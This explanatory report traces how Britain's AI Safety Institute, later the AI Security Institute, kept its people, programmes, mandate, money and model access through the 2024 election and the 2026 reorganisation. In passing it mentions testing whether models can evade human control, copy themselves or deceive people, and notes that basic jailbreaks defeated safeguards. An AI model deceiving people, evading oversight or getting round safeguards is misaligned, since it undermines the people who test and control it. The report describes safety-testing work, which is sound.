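# How the UK AI Safety Institute survived a change of government and a change of name

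## What the institute is, and who leaves when a British government changes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test the most advanced AI models, often before their developers release them, and study the risks they pose. The institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, passed to Labour after the general election of July 2024 and took its present name in February 2025. In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and broke up the ministry the institute had belonged to.

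Testing a model before its release is called pre-deployment testing. The institute's researchers measure, among other things, how much a model can help with a cyber attack, how well its safeguards stop misuse, and whether it can evade human attempts to control it. They also study alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their makers intend, and publish software for other testers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that several other national institutes use Inspect, the institute's testing framework. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had more than 100 technical staff, £66 million of funding per financial year and more than £15 million for research grants.

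The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out the institute's original terms in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented to Parliament that November. DSIT gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three functions: testing advanced systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. The institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for any decision to release one.

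| Name | Period | Prime minister | Responsible minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Taskforce, then Frontier AI Taskforce | April to November 2023 | Rishi Sunak (Conservative) | Michelle Donelan; Chloe Smith during Donelan's leave |
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to July 2024 | Rishi Sunak | Michelle Donelan |
| AI Safety Institute | July 2024 to 14 February 2025 | Keir Starmer (Labour) | Peter Kyle |
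| AI Security Institute | 14 February to September 2025 | Keir Starmer | Peter Kyle |
| AI Security Institute | September 2025 to July 2026 | Keir Starmer | Liz Kendall |
| AI Security Institute | Since July 2026 | Andy Burnham (Labour) | Kanishka Narayan, minister for AI |

Donelan, Smith, Kyle and Kendall each ran DSIT as secretary of state. Narayan's post is more junior, though he attends Cabinet. He holds it jointly in the business ministry and the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other ministries. Louise Haigh is the senior minister in the Cabinet Office.

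### Who goes and who stays

A British government can lose power at a general election, as Sunak's did on 4 July 2024. The governing party can also replace its leader between elections, and the new leader then becomes prime minister, as Burnham did on 20 July 2026. In both cases the new prime minister chooses the ministers, and many can leave even when the same party stays in power. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists 35 people who left government that month, including Kyle and Kendall. Burnham replaced all eight Cabinet Office ministers, according to *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation*, a review by the Institute for Government, a think tank. Narayan is a partial exception to this turnover. *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026), a note by the law firm Akin Gump, records that his junior post under Starmer had already covered the institute.

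Special advisers leave with their ministers. They are political appointees whom ministers choose personally to give partisan help that permanent officials may not give. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, a special adviser's appointment ends when the minister leaves their post or, if a general election comes first, at the end of the day after polling day. A new minister who wants to keep the same adviser must make a new appointment.

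Permanent civil servants stay in their posts. The 2010 Act requires a code of conduct under which they must serve the government of the day, whatever its politics. The Act also requires the civil service to select people on merit after fair and open competition, so an incoming minister cannot simply fill a ministry with supporters. Section 12 allows exceptions where the needs of the service justify them, and the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions* lists these under ten headings. The Commission, which regulates recruitment, reviewed the exceptions that departments had made on their own authority in July and August 2024, just after Labour took office. It found fewer than was typical for a two-month period.

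During an election campaign, ministers remain in office while civil servants hold back new announcements and write briefings for whichever party wins. A new minister therefore inherits a unit such as the institute already in operation, along with a briefing on it from the officials who run it.

These rules mean only that nobody on the institute's permanent staff has to leave because of an election result. They do not stop a researcher from leaving for a better-paid job, and they do not cover outside figures such as the institute's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, in the way they cover officials. They also do not protect the unit itself, because a minister can close a team while all its members stay employed elsewhere in the civil service.

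### What a minister can change without Parliament

How easily a minister can change or close a government unit depends on its legal form. The institute is a directorate, a division of a ministry staffed by civil servants and controlled by ministers. It has no legal identity of its own, so the ministry employs its staff, holds its budget and enters into its contracts. Parliament votes money to ministries each year, but ministers and officials largely decide how to divide a ministry's running costs among its directorates. A minister can rename, merge, shrink or close a directorate simply by deciding to, and a prime minister can move it to another ministry.

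Parliament usually learns of such decisions through a written statement, on which it does not vote. DSIT announced the institute's present name on 14 February 2025 (AI Now Institute, *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*), and Kyle's statement to Parliament came ten days later (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Burnham moved faster, giving responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office in a written statement on 21 July 2026, his first full day in office, as part of a wider reorganisation. The changes were to take practical effect that day "where possible" (Markson, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, 2026). Parliament's Science and Technology Committee heard witnesses on the reorganisation on 15 September, eight weeks later (*Machinery of government changes*, 2026).

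Prime ministers can reorganise whole ministries too. BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* describes how Sunak created DSIT in 2023 and how Starmer's government added digital units from the Cabinet Office to it in 2024. Burnham then shared out DSIT's functions. Moving a function that an Act gives to a particular minister can require a formal order laid before Parliament, but no Act had given the institute any functions.

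The institute's exact place in the new structure has been a little unclear. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, placed it in the Cabinet Office. Two days later, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* placed it in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new body that combines the prime minister's staff with the core of the Cabinet Office. (The same office houses the AI Taskforce of 2026, which directs the government's AI strategy and is unrelated to the similarly named Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023.) At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT, at the foot of the page containing de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

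Arm's-length bodies are further from ministers. They run their own daily affairs under a chief executive or a board, while a minister sets their broad aims and usually their budgets. Some, called executive agencies, are legally part of a ministry, and ministers can create or close them without an Act of Parliament. Others are companies or hold a royal charter. Distance from ministers makes interference slower and more visible, because ministers have to overrule a board and often rewrite a published agreement, but it does not always make the body hard to abolish.

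A statutory body owes its existence and powers to an Act of Parliament. One example is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, an arm's-length funder of high-risk research that Parliament created by an Act of 2022. A minister cannot abolish such a body or change its legal duties by announcement, because either step requires a new Act or an order under powers that Parliament has already granted. But the minister usually keeps some influence through the budget and board appointments, so a government can weaken a statutory body without repealing its Act.

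The institute has never had this protection. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government planned to give it statutory powers. The reply, *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025), opened with the government's general view that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that by October 2026 ministers had tabled a clause in a cyber security bill that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems. Such a power would not necessarily protect the institute, because Parliament could give a minister the right to demand a model for testing without making the team that tests it any harder to close.

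### Five things to check

No Act of Parliament defines the institute, so saying that it survived could mean several things. Its name and ministry are poor guides to whether it did, because ministers changed both by announcement, and either could change while the work went on. In this report, survival means continuity in people, programmes, mandate, money and access to company models, any of which can continue while another does not.

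The people are the institute's leaders and its technical staff. The institute competes with AI companies for researchers, so some turnover is normal and a single departure is weak evidence of a break. A break would mean that most of the leaders left within months of a change of government, or that so many specialists left that a team could no longer do its work. Headline staff figures can miss such losses. The institute said in June 2026 that it had more than 100 technical staff, and Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, gave Parliament the same figure in October, after Burnham's arrival. Both statements could be true even if a technical staff of 150 had lost a quarter of its members in between.

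Programmes are the tests in particular areas of risk, research projects, grants and shared software that those people work on. A programme can move to a new team or take a new title and still continue. It ends if ministers or managers stop it and nobody takes it up, which should show in what the institute publishes and funds from year to year.

The mandate is whatever ministers have put in writing, and the way to check it is to lay their documents side by side. The 2023 paper named four areas for early testing:

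- abilities open to misuse, for instance in cyber crime or in biology and chemistry
- effects on society, such as bias and damage to democracy
- the safety and security of the systems themselves, including how well their safeguards hold
- loss of human control

*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, September 2026) described the institute's purpose as understanding the capabilities and risks of the most advanced systems, working with developers on security and alignment before release, and grounding government policy in independent evidence. A difference in wording alone is weak evidence that the mandate has changed, because ministers choose their words to suit the occasion. The mandate itself would change if ministers dropped one of the four areas or one of the three original functions, or turned the institute into something the 2023 paper had ruled out, such as a regulator.

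The figures to follow are the institute's yearly budget after inflation and its computing power, since it also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. A funding announcement may refer to money promised over several years, allocated for one year or actually spent, and governments tend to publicise the largest figure. A real-terms cut in the yearly budget or the withdrawal of money already promised would count as a break, but a smaller rise than the institute had hoped for would not.

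Access to company models is the one item on the list that ministers cannot supply by themselves. This access is voluntary. No law obliges a company to let the institute test its models, and a company that gives permission can withdraw it. A break would occur if a leading developer stopped providing models before release, or provided them too late for the results to matter. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe an interruption in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. The interruption came two months after Burnham took office, but the request came from Washington. A loss of staff or money that follows a change of government may likewise have another cause.

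## From taskforce to institute under Sunak, April 2023 to July 2024

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Sunak and Donelan announced on 24 April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Its purpose was wider than testing, as it was meant to help Britain build and adopt foundation models. These are AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, that are trained on very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of task. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the taskforce would invest in infrastructure for these models and in buying them for public services, and the first pilots would start within six months. Donelan said that it would prioritise safety and reliability, because businesses and the public had to trust the technology before they would use it.

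Over the next five months the taskforce's emphasis moved to the dangers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and surprised them by asking about the risks of AI, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June ministers made safety research a "key focus" for the months before an international AI safety summit that Britain was to host in November. On 7 September they renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to a written statement republished on Parallel Parliament (2023), the new name acknowledged the unit's role in "evaluating risk at the frontier of AI".

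### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

Ministers said from the start, in the April press release, that they had modelled the unit on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid vaccines. A junior minister repeated the comparison to Parliament in May (Scully, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). According to TIME, the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, helped design the unit on that model. When ministers named Hogarth as chair in June, they said the unit would have the "same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, so that he could make decisions quickly (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*).

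The taskforce seems to have resembled the Vaccine Taskforce more in its choice of leader and speed of work than in any special powers. In its first progress report, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". It was a team within DSIT, and the department's permanent secretary, its most senior official, was accountable for the taskforce's spending. The Treasury applied its usual spending controls, and DSIT's ordinary policy on conflicts of interest covered every appointment. Hogarth wrote four progress reports between September 2023 and May 2024 and never mentioned the Vaccine Taskforce in them. He preferred to call the unit a start-up inside government.

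### The founding team

Hogarth came from outside government. He had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He took no pay for the role and reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

His investments were a problem because his team would be testing Anthropic's models and he had been an early backer of the company, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) notes. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary, told MPs in December 2023 that she had gone through every line of his portfolio with him, and that he had agreed to sell all his holdings in the unit's area of work. He would receive only what they had been worth on the day of his appointment, so that he could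 not profit from anything he learned in the job. Rebecca Long Bailey, a member of the committee, objected that the public would have to take the department's word for this. Munby replied that this was how the process usually worked in government.

Ollie Ilott, the director, had worked closely with Sunak but was a career official, not a political appointee. He came from Downing Street, where he had led the civil servants who handled the prime minister's domestic business. Before that he had headed the Cabinet Office staff who planned the response to Covid during 2020, and he had also managed officials working on the Brexit negotiations and legislation. Hogarth, who admitted in the first report that he was still learning to speak "civil service", put Ilott in charge of the officials who worked alongside the researchers.

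Henry de Zoete, now the institute's director, was Sunak's AI adviser in Downing Street until 2024. In that role he led the work of establishing the institute, according to the UK government's official biography, *Henry De Zoete*.

The first researchers came from universities, companies and charities. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director and kept his university post. David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research programme in the months before the summit. Others had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and non-profit groups such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. The unit brought in outside organisations for work its own staff could not yet do. Trail of Bits, a security company, studied the overlap between AI and cyber attacks, and ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, helped assess risks that slightly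 more capable models might pose.

An advisory board linked the unit to the security services 17 months before "security" became part of the institute's name. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* lists the board's first seven members. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Paul Christiano, who had led a language model alignment team at OpenAI. Three held national security posts in government, among them Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The other two were Clifford, the vice-chair, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a senior doctor.

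### From one researcher to more than 30

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Rajkumar had three years of experience in the field and had paused his PhD in April to join the department as an adviser to Donelan. Hogarth mentioned this in his first report, which said "one frontier AI researcher", and again in his fourth, which said "just one AI researcher". The first wording is more likely to be accurate, since the department could easily have employed other people with some training in AI.

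Hogarth's first two reports gave the combined years his researchers had spent working on frontier AI, but no headcount. He promised to hold himself accountable for this total, which rose from 3 years in June to more than 50 by 7 September and 150 by 30 October. The second report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) announced the October figure under the claim that the research team's "capacity" had tripled, which does not mean that the number of researchers had tripled.

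An undated written answer on Parallel Parliament gives the earliest count of people after Rajkumar, 14 DSIT researchers "as part of the Frontier AI Taskforce". Ministers must have given the answer while the unit had that name, between 7 September and 2 November 2023, probably in October. On 5 February 2024, Hogarth's third report, *AI Safety Institute* (2024), put the number of technical researchers at 23 and set a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the number at more than 30 in May.

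| Date | Number | Whom the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | Frontier AI researchers in the whole of DSIT | Frontier AI Taskforce, first report |
| Probably October 2023 | 14 | Researchers in the Frontier AI Taskforce | Parallel Parliament |
| 5 February 2024 | 23 | Technical researchers at the institute | Hogarth, third report |
| May 2024 | More than 30 | Technical researchers at the institute | AI Safety Institute, fourth report |

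These figures show fast growth from almost nothing, but they are not fully comparable. The first covers a whole ministry, while the others cover a single team. None separates full-time staff from part-time staff such as Gal, who also worked at a university.

After the summit, the team's combined experience grew much more slowly than its headcount, rising from 150 years in November to 168 in January. If those totals covered 14 people in the autumn and 23 by the new year, the average fell from almost 11 years to a little over 7. This calculation is rough because the two measures may not cover exactly the same people. The fall would fit a team that began with a few very senior researchers and then hired younger ones. Hogarth described persuading leading researchers to join as the hardest part of the job, because the government could not match what companies paid.

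Counts of officials are much larger and cover different people. Munby told the committee in December 2023 that about 120 people worked in DSIT's dedicated AI teams. Two months later a junior minister, Bhatti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put the combined staff of the department's AI Policy Directorate and the institute at roughly 200. That total included people who worked on regulation, strategy and international relations, so it gives little indication of how many could test a model.

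### What passed to the institute in November 2023

Sunak announced on 26 October that he would create an AI Safety Institute, and it came into being on 2 November, the last day of the summit at Bletchley Park. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan (2023) described the change from taskforce to institute as a move to "a more permanent structure". The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* used the phrase "permanent footing".

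The institute was called "permanent", but no Act of Parliament guaranteed that it would be. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that the institute would receive the Frontier AI Taskforce's 2024–25 funding again each year to the end of the decade, as long as it could show that it still needed that much. The department did not specify the yearly amount. It cited the initial £100 million as evidence that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country, although in April ministers had intended that money for infrastructure and public services as well.

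The taskforce became the institute under the same prime minister, technology secretary and ministry, so this was an easy test of continuity. Ministers kept Hogarth as chair, Ilott as director and the advisory board, and the research team became the core of the institute. Of the four researchers whose arrival Hogarth had announced in his first two reports, Gal was still a research director in May 2024, and Jade Leung, who had come from OpenAI in October to work on safety protocols and governance, had become chief technology officer.

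The other two had left by February. Krueger's departure was no surprise, since he had come to help plan research before the summit. The departure of Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI, was less expected, because Hogarth had announced her arrival only in October. Hogarth wrote that the institute had agreed with her to find "other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could concentrate on other projects. In the same report he named Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, to lead the work on societal impacts. Geoffrey Irving joined at the same time as a third research director, from Google DeepMind, where he had led a team working on alignment.

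The subjects of the research also carried over, with some regrouping. For the summit, the Frontier AI Taskforce prepared ten-minute demonstrations of four kinds of risk:

- misuse
- harm to society
- loss of human control
- unpredictable progress

By February 2024 the institute was testing for misuse and societal impacts under much the same headings. A third, autonomous systems, covered much of the earlier concern about loss of control, including whether a model could copy itself, deceive people or create more powerful models. The fourth was now safeguards against misuse.

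The network of outside partners grew from 11 members in October to more than 20 in February, when Hogarth wrote that it had doubled. He did not list them all, so one or two earlier partners could have dropped out. The AI companies had promised the Frontier AI Taskforce early access to their models, but DSIT could say only that it would seek the same for the institute.

Two of the unit's original tasks, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities, did not move to the institute. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported the next day that they stayed in DSIT as policy work. But in December Donelan told the committee that the Cabinet Office and Downing Street had set up a separate incubator to look at AI in public services. A central AI risk function, which kept the government's register of AI risks and had 10 officials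 in February 2024, also remained in DSIT but outside the institute.

The people and the safety work therefore carried over almost intact, but the mandate was much narrower than the one Sunak and Donelan had announced in April. Someone who had supported the original unit for its public-service pilots could reasonably have seen the November change as a break from the original plan.

A government can let an advisory body lapse without abolishing it, as it did with the older AI Council, a group of outside experts. Its members had fixed terms of up to three years. When the terms ran out in 2023, DSIT did not renew them and said that it would set up a wider group of advisers (Scully, 2023, *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*).

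### What Labour would inherit

By the election on 4 July 2024, the institute had teams testing models for several kinds of danger. Their April tests of publicly available models give the best view of their work before the vote. The tests covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. Some models could supply knowledge useful for both good and harmful purposes, but they struggled in other areas. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, got past the models' safeguards.

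*Our First Year*, a November 2024 review by Ilott and Leung, explains how such tests work. Automated tests put hundreds of questions to a model to get a quick measure of what it can do. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through realistic scenarios with the model. The most demanding method is the uplift study, which resembles a medical trial. Ordinary users, such as novices or computer science students, attempt a potentially harmful task with AI help, and researchers measure how much the AI improves their performance. Ilott and Leung counted 16 models that the institute had evaluated by then, including any evaluated during four months under Labour.

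The institute had also begun testing frontier models before release. Hogarth reported in May that it had tested one, which he did not name. Three people with knowledge of the matter later told TIME that Google's Gemini Ultra was among the models the institute examined early. Two of them said the test found no significant risks that were not already known.

A growing share of the institute's work was on agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. Its researchers built their own agents to see how much current models could do, and in May these agents placed the institute among the top three teams on GAIA, a public test of general AI assistants.

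Inspect, the institute's testing software, was the programme that least depended on the next government's approval. The institute released it on 10 May under an open-source licence, which lets anyone use and adapt the code for free. A later minister could stop funding its development but could not take the code back from people already using it. Donelan said in the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) that she had cleared the release herself. The software runs a model through a set of tasks and produces a score. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists its ready-made parts for writing prompts, holding longer conversations, letting a model use other software and having one model grade another's answers.

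The scientific report on AI safety tied the institute to other governments. Countries at the Bletchley summit had agreed to jointly review the evidence on advanced AI's capabilities and risks. Bengio chaired the review, and the institute provided the secretariat, the staff who organise the work. An interim version came out in May 2024, with contributions from representatives of 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The final version was due after the British election, before a summit in France. A government that withdrew the secretariat partway through would have let down 30 countries, and this probably protected the institute better than any promise Sunak could make about the rest of the decade.

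The agreement with the American institute was looser. Donelan and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, signed it on 1 April 2024 as a memorandum of understanding, which is normally not legally binding. In the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), Donelan told MPs that it would let the two institutes develop an "interoperable programme of work", meaning their methods would fit together. They planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *UK and US Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* (2024). In May Donelan added a partnership with Canada to exchange expertise and staff, and either partner could let this or the American agreement lapse by doing nothing.

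Hogarth announced two further plans in his fourth report, in the same week that Sunak called the election. Donelan was to present the first, a programme to make society more resilient to the risks of AI, at that week's summit in Seoul. The second was an office in San Francisco, where the institute hoped to recruit American specialists and work more closely with its US counterpart. The institute had not yet advertised any jobs there, so an incoming minister could have cancelled the office without dismissing anyone.

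## The 2024 election and Labour's first seven months

Before winning the election of 4 July 2024, Labour had said it would keep the institute. Peter Kyle, the shadow technology secretary, became technology secretary. Over the next seven months he repeatedly promised to give the institute a basis in law, but he introduced no bill. The institute kept its chair, director and main programmes, while ministers cut or reconsidered several other AI projects.

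### What Labour promised

Sunak's government had created the institute without regulating the companies whose models it tested. Labour promised to regulate those companies, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, an overview of British AI regulation. In February 2024 Kyle said a Labour government would require AI companies by law to safety-test their systems and share the results. According to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*, he wanted this to replace the voluntary deal from the Bletchley summit because politicians had been "behind the curve" on social media.

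Kyle spoke about the institute at London Tech Week on 12 June, three weeks before the vote. Davies (2024), in *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety*, reported that Kyle would keep the institute but "put it on a statutory footing", which would take an Act of Parliament. He would also make the leading companies release their safety data. He presented this as a modest step that would hold companies to standards they had already accepted and extend those standards to newcomers.

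The party's formal commitment was narrower. Labour's election manifesto, *Change* (2024), promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", in a passage that does not mention the institute. A minister could therefore have kept the manifesto promise on AI by regulating the companies and leaving the institute as it was, though not the promise Kyle had made in his speech.

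Two weeks after the election, the King's Speech set out the laws ministers planned for the new session of Parliament. The official text, the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), gives the names of planned bills in brackets after the policies they would carry out, but gives none after the sentence on AI. That sentence says only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reported that the programme included more than 35 bills but that ministers had not proposed a specific law on AI.

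Kyle made a firmer promise on 26 July, in a written statement that the UK Parliament published as *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). The law would put the institute on a statutory footing and give it "a permanent remit to enhance the safety of AI over the longer term". He said he would "shortly" launch a consultation on the proposals. But most of the statement was about economic growth. Kyle had given Matt Clifford, the vice-chair of the institute's advisory board, until September to write a plan for spreading AI through the economy and public services.

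Kyle told a Financial Times conference on 6 November that the bill would also move the institute further from ministers by making it an arm's-length body with "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens", according to the extract in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* dates this plan to soon after the election, when Kyle described the bill to executives from Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. The plan went beyond putting the institute on a statutory footing, since an Act could have given it legal powers while leaving it inside DSIT.

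Reports of the November speech differ on when the bill would come. According to the Financial Times extract, Kyle promised to present it to MPs in the current parliament, which could run until 2029. Tech Monitor reported that he would present it in the current session, and a session usually lasts a year or two. Under either version, Kyle could have waited well beyond January 2025 and still kept his promise.

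The planned duties on companies were mild. A minister told the House of Lords on 21 November that the law would build on the companies' existing voluntary commitments and strengthen the institute's role, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). Hersey's *UK’s AI safety code won’t be stricter when made law* (2024) reported that in December Kyle assured MPs that companies would not face stricter conditions on safety testing once the voluntary code became law. Even a law that only repeated the code would have mattered to the institute, because companies could no longer have withdrawn from the arrangement at will.

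The institute's leaders publicly supported the plan. In their November review of the first year, Ilott and Leung called it "a critical step" towards the power and independence the institute needed. Officials seldom criticise a minister's policy in public, so this is weak evidence of their private views. But it does show that they were asking for more authority, when they could have kept quiet and hoped the new ministers would leave them alone.

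The consultation had still not begun in January 2025. In a reply to a House of Commons committee that month, the government again promised to publish it "shortly", according to A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The law was now meant to strengthen the institute's role in leading "voluntary collaboration" with developers. The difficulty of the subject may explain part of the delay. While DSIT was drafting the bill, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* pointed out that experts disagreed about which risks were most pressing and how best to test for them. Parliament has still not passed the law.

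### Who stayed and who left

Hogarth, Ilott and Leung, who held the institute's three most senior posts, all stayed after the election. Six months later, in January 2025, TIME described them as chair, director and chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, one of the three research directors, was chief scientist by then.

It is less clear whether the other two research directors, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield, had stayed. Neither TIME's article nor Ilott and Leung's review mentions them, but neither was meant to list the staff, so the omission doesn't suggest that they had left.

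| Post | Before the election | By January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | Ian Hogarth |
| Director | Ollie Ilott | Ollie Ilott |
| Chief technology officer | Jade Leung | Jade Leung |
| Research directors | Yarin Gal, Chris Summerfield, Geoffrey Irving | Irving was chief scientist; unclear for Gal and Summerfield |
| Technology secretary | Michelle Donelan | Peter Kyle |
| AI adviser in Downing Street | Henry de Zoete | Matt Clifford |
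| Adviser on AI in DSIT | Nitarshan Rajkumar | Rajkumar had left; successor unclear |

The political posts around the institute changed much more; Donelan and de Zoete both left theirs in 2024. Clifford had helped Sunak organise the Bletchley summit. HT World's *UK AI adviser to step down after six months* records that he then became Starmer's adviser on AI opportunities and also sat on the institute's advisory board. Labour was therefore taking advice on AI from someone who had helped design the institute and had little reason to want it closed.

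Rajkumar's departure looks the most like a political decision. Hogarth recalled in AISI's third progress report that he and Rajkumar, then Donelan's adviser, had recruited the first researchers together. On 5 August 2024 Rajkumar announced that he had left the civil service, without giving a reason. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) included warm tributes from Hogarth and Clifford.

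On 29 August Martin Coulter of Reuters, citing three anonymous sources close to DSIT, reported that Kyle had sacked Rajkumar in July. Coulter noted that Rajkumar had not said publicly that his contract had been ended. The two accounts are compatible, because people who lose a job often announce only that they have left it. Three sources make the report fairly credible, though they may all have heard the story from the same person.

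If the report is right, Kyle chose to sack Rajkumar later in July, though the rules did not require it. A special adviser's job would have ended automatically on the day after the election, so Rajkumar probably had some other kind of contract. Coulter observed that new governments often bring in their own advisers, but some people in the industry thought Kyle had made an unnecessary mistake. Jordan Sullivan of the Startup Coalition, a lobby group, called the departure a "huge loss to the UK civil service".

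The loss to the institute itself was smaller, because Rajkumar advised on policy and the testing teams lost no specialist when he left. But the institute lost an ally in the department who knew why its founders had built it as they had.

### What continued and what ministers cut

The main programmes from Sunak's time were still running in November. The tests that Ilott and Leung described covered much the same subjects as before the election. The institute still provided the secretariat for Yoshua Bengio's international scientific report. It had also run several tests with its American counterpart under their April agreement.

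Some of the institute's work had grown. It was about to add dozens of ready-made tests to Inspect, its free testing software, and was offering outside researchers a bounty for new ones. It was also funding research into the wider risks that AI poses to society, apparently under the resilience programme that Hogarth had announced in May.

Hogarth's other plan from May, the San Francisco office, was in more doubt. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* had reported that the office would open over the summer, starting with a research director and a team of technical staff. In August Coulter reported that the government was considering scrapping it. The institute had intended to pay local market rates, which Coulter put at more than $100,000 a person, and ministers were looking for savings before the autumn budget.

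Coulter heard this from one source close to DSIT, who also said that "reining in the AI safety stuff" was an easy way for Labour to look different from the Conservatives. That view of ministers' motives fits badly with Kyle's promise a month earlier to make the institute permanent.

The Reuters report shows at most that ministers were thinking about dropping the office. Neither the government nor the institute seems to have announced a decision afterwards. Ilott and Leung did not mention the office in November, which suggests that it was not yet an important part of the institute's work. That month, the UK government and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, held a conference in the city where companies compared their safety plans, so ministers were still willing to pay for activity there.

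Labour's largest cuts to AI were to computing. In August, ministers shelved £1.3 billion that the Conservatives had promised, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. Of this, £800 million was for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh that would have been 50 times faster than any existing British machine. The other £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, a scheme that funds computing power for AI work. City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite* reported that a separate £300 million for the scheme was already in place and would continue.

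The two parties disagreed about whether this was a cut. DSIT said that the Conservatives had announced the money without putting it in the department's budget. Kyle told a House of Lords committee in November that the supercomputer project "did not exist in the first place", as Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reported. The Conservatives replied that officials had expected DSIT to underspend that year. One year's underspend would not have paid for an £800 million machine, so Kyle's case seems stronger. The University of Edinburgh had believed the promise and spent £31 million on a building for the computer.

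The institute cannot have been using either cancelled project, because nobody had built the supercomputer or spent the extra £500 million. Its tests of unreleased models did not depend on them either, because, according to TIME, its researchers ran those tests by connecting to the companies' own machines. The institute may have lost some future capacity for research that requires its own computing power, such as training or modifying a model to study how it behaves. Neither the BBC nor Times Higher Education reported any effect on the institute or any cut to its own budget.

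### Five technical hires in the first weeks

The best evidence that hiring continued under Labour comes from two DSIT replies to Freedom of Information requests. Both concern appointments by exception, which are made without open competition. DSIT's *Response* (2024) of 12 September lists such appointments from 4 July to 19 August. Five of its 15 rows are for technical staff at the institute, more than for any other unit named in the list.

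DSIT wrote in the covering text that it had appointed 14 people, not 15. Its other reply, *Response* (2024) of 30 August, helps to show which number is right. It records 13 appointments in July and three in August, broken down by grade.

| Grade, highest first | List, 4 July to 19 August | Of these, institute technical staff | Count, 4 July to 30 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Civil Service, pay band 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
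| Grade 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Grade 7 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Senior Executive Officer | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Higher Executive Officer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
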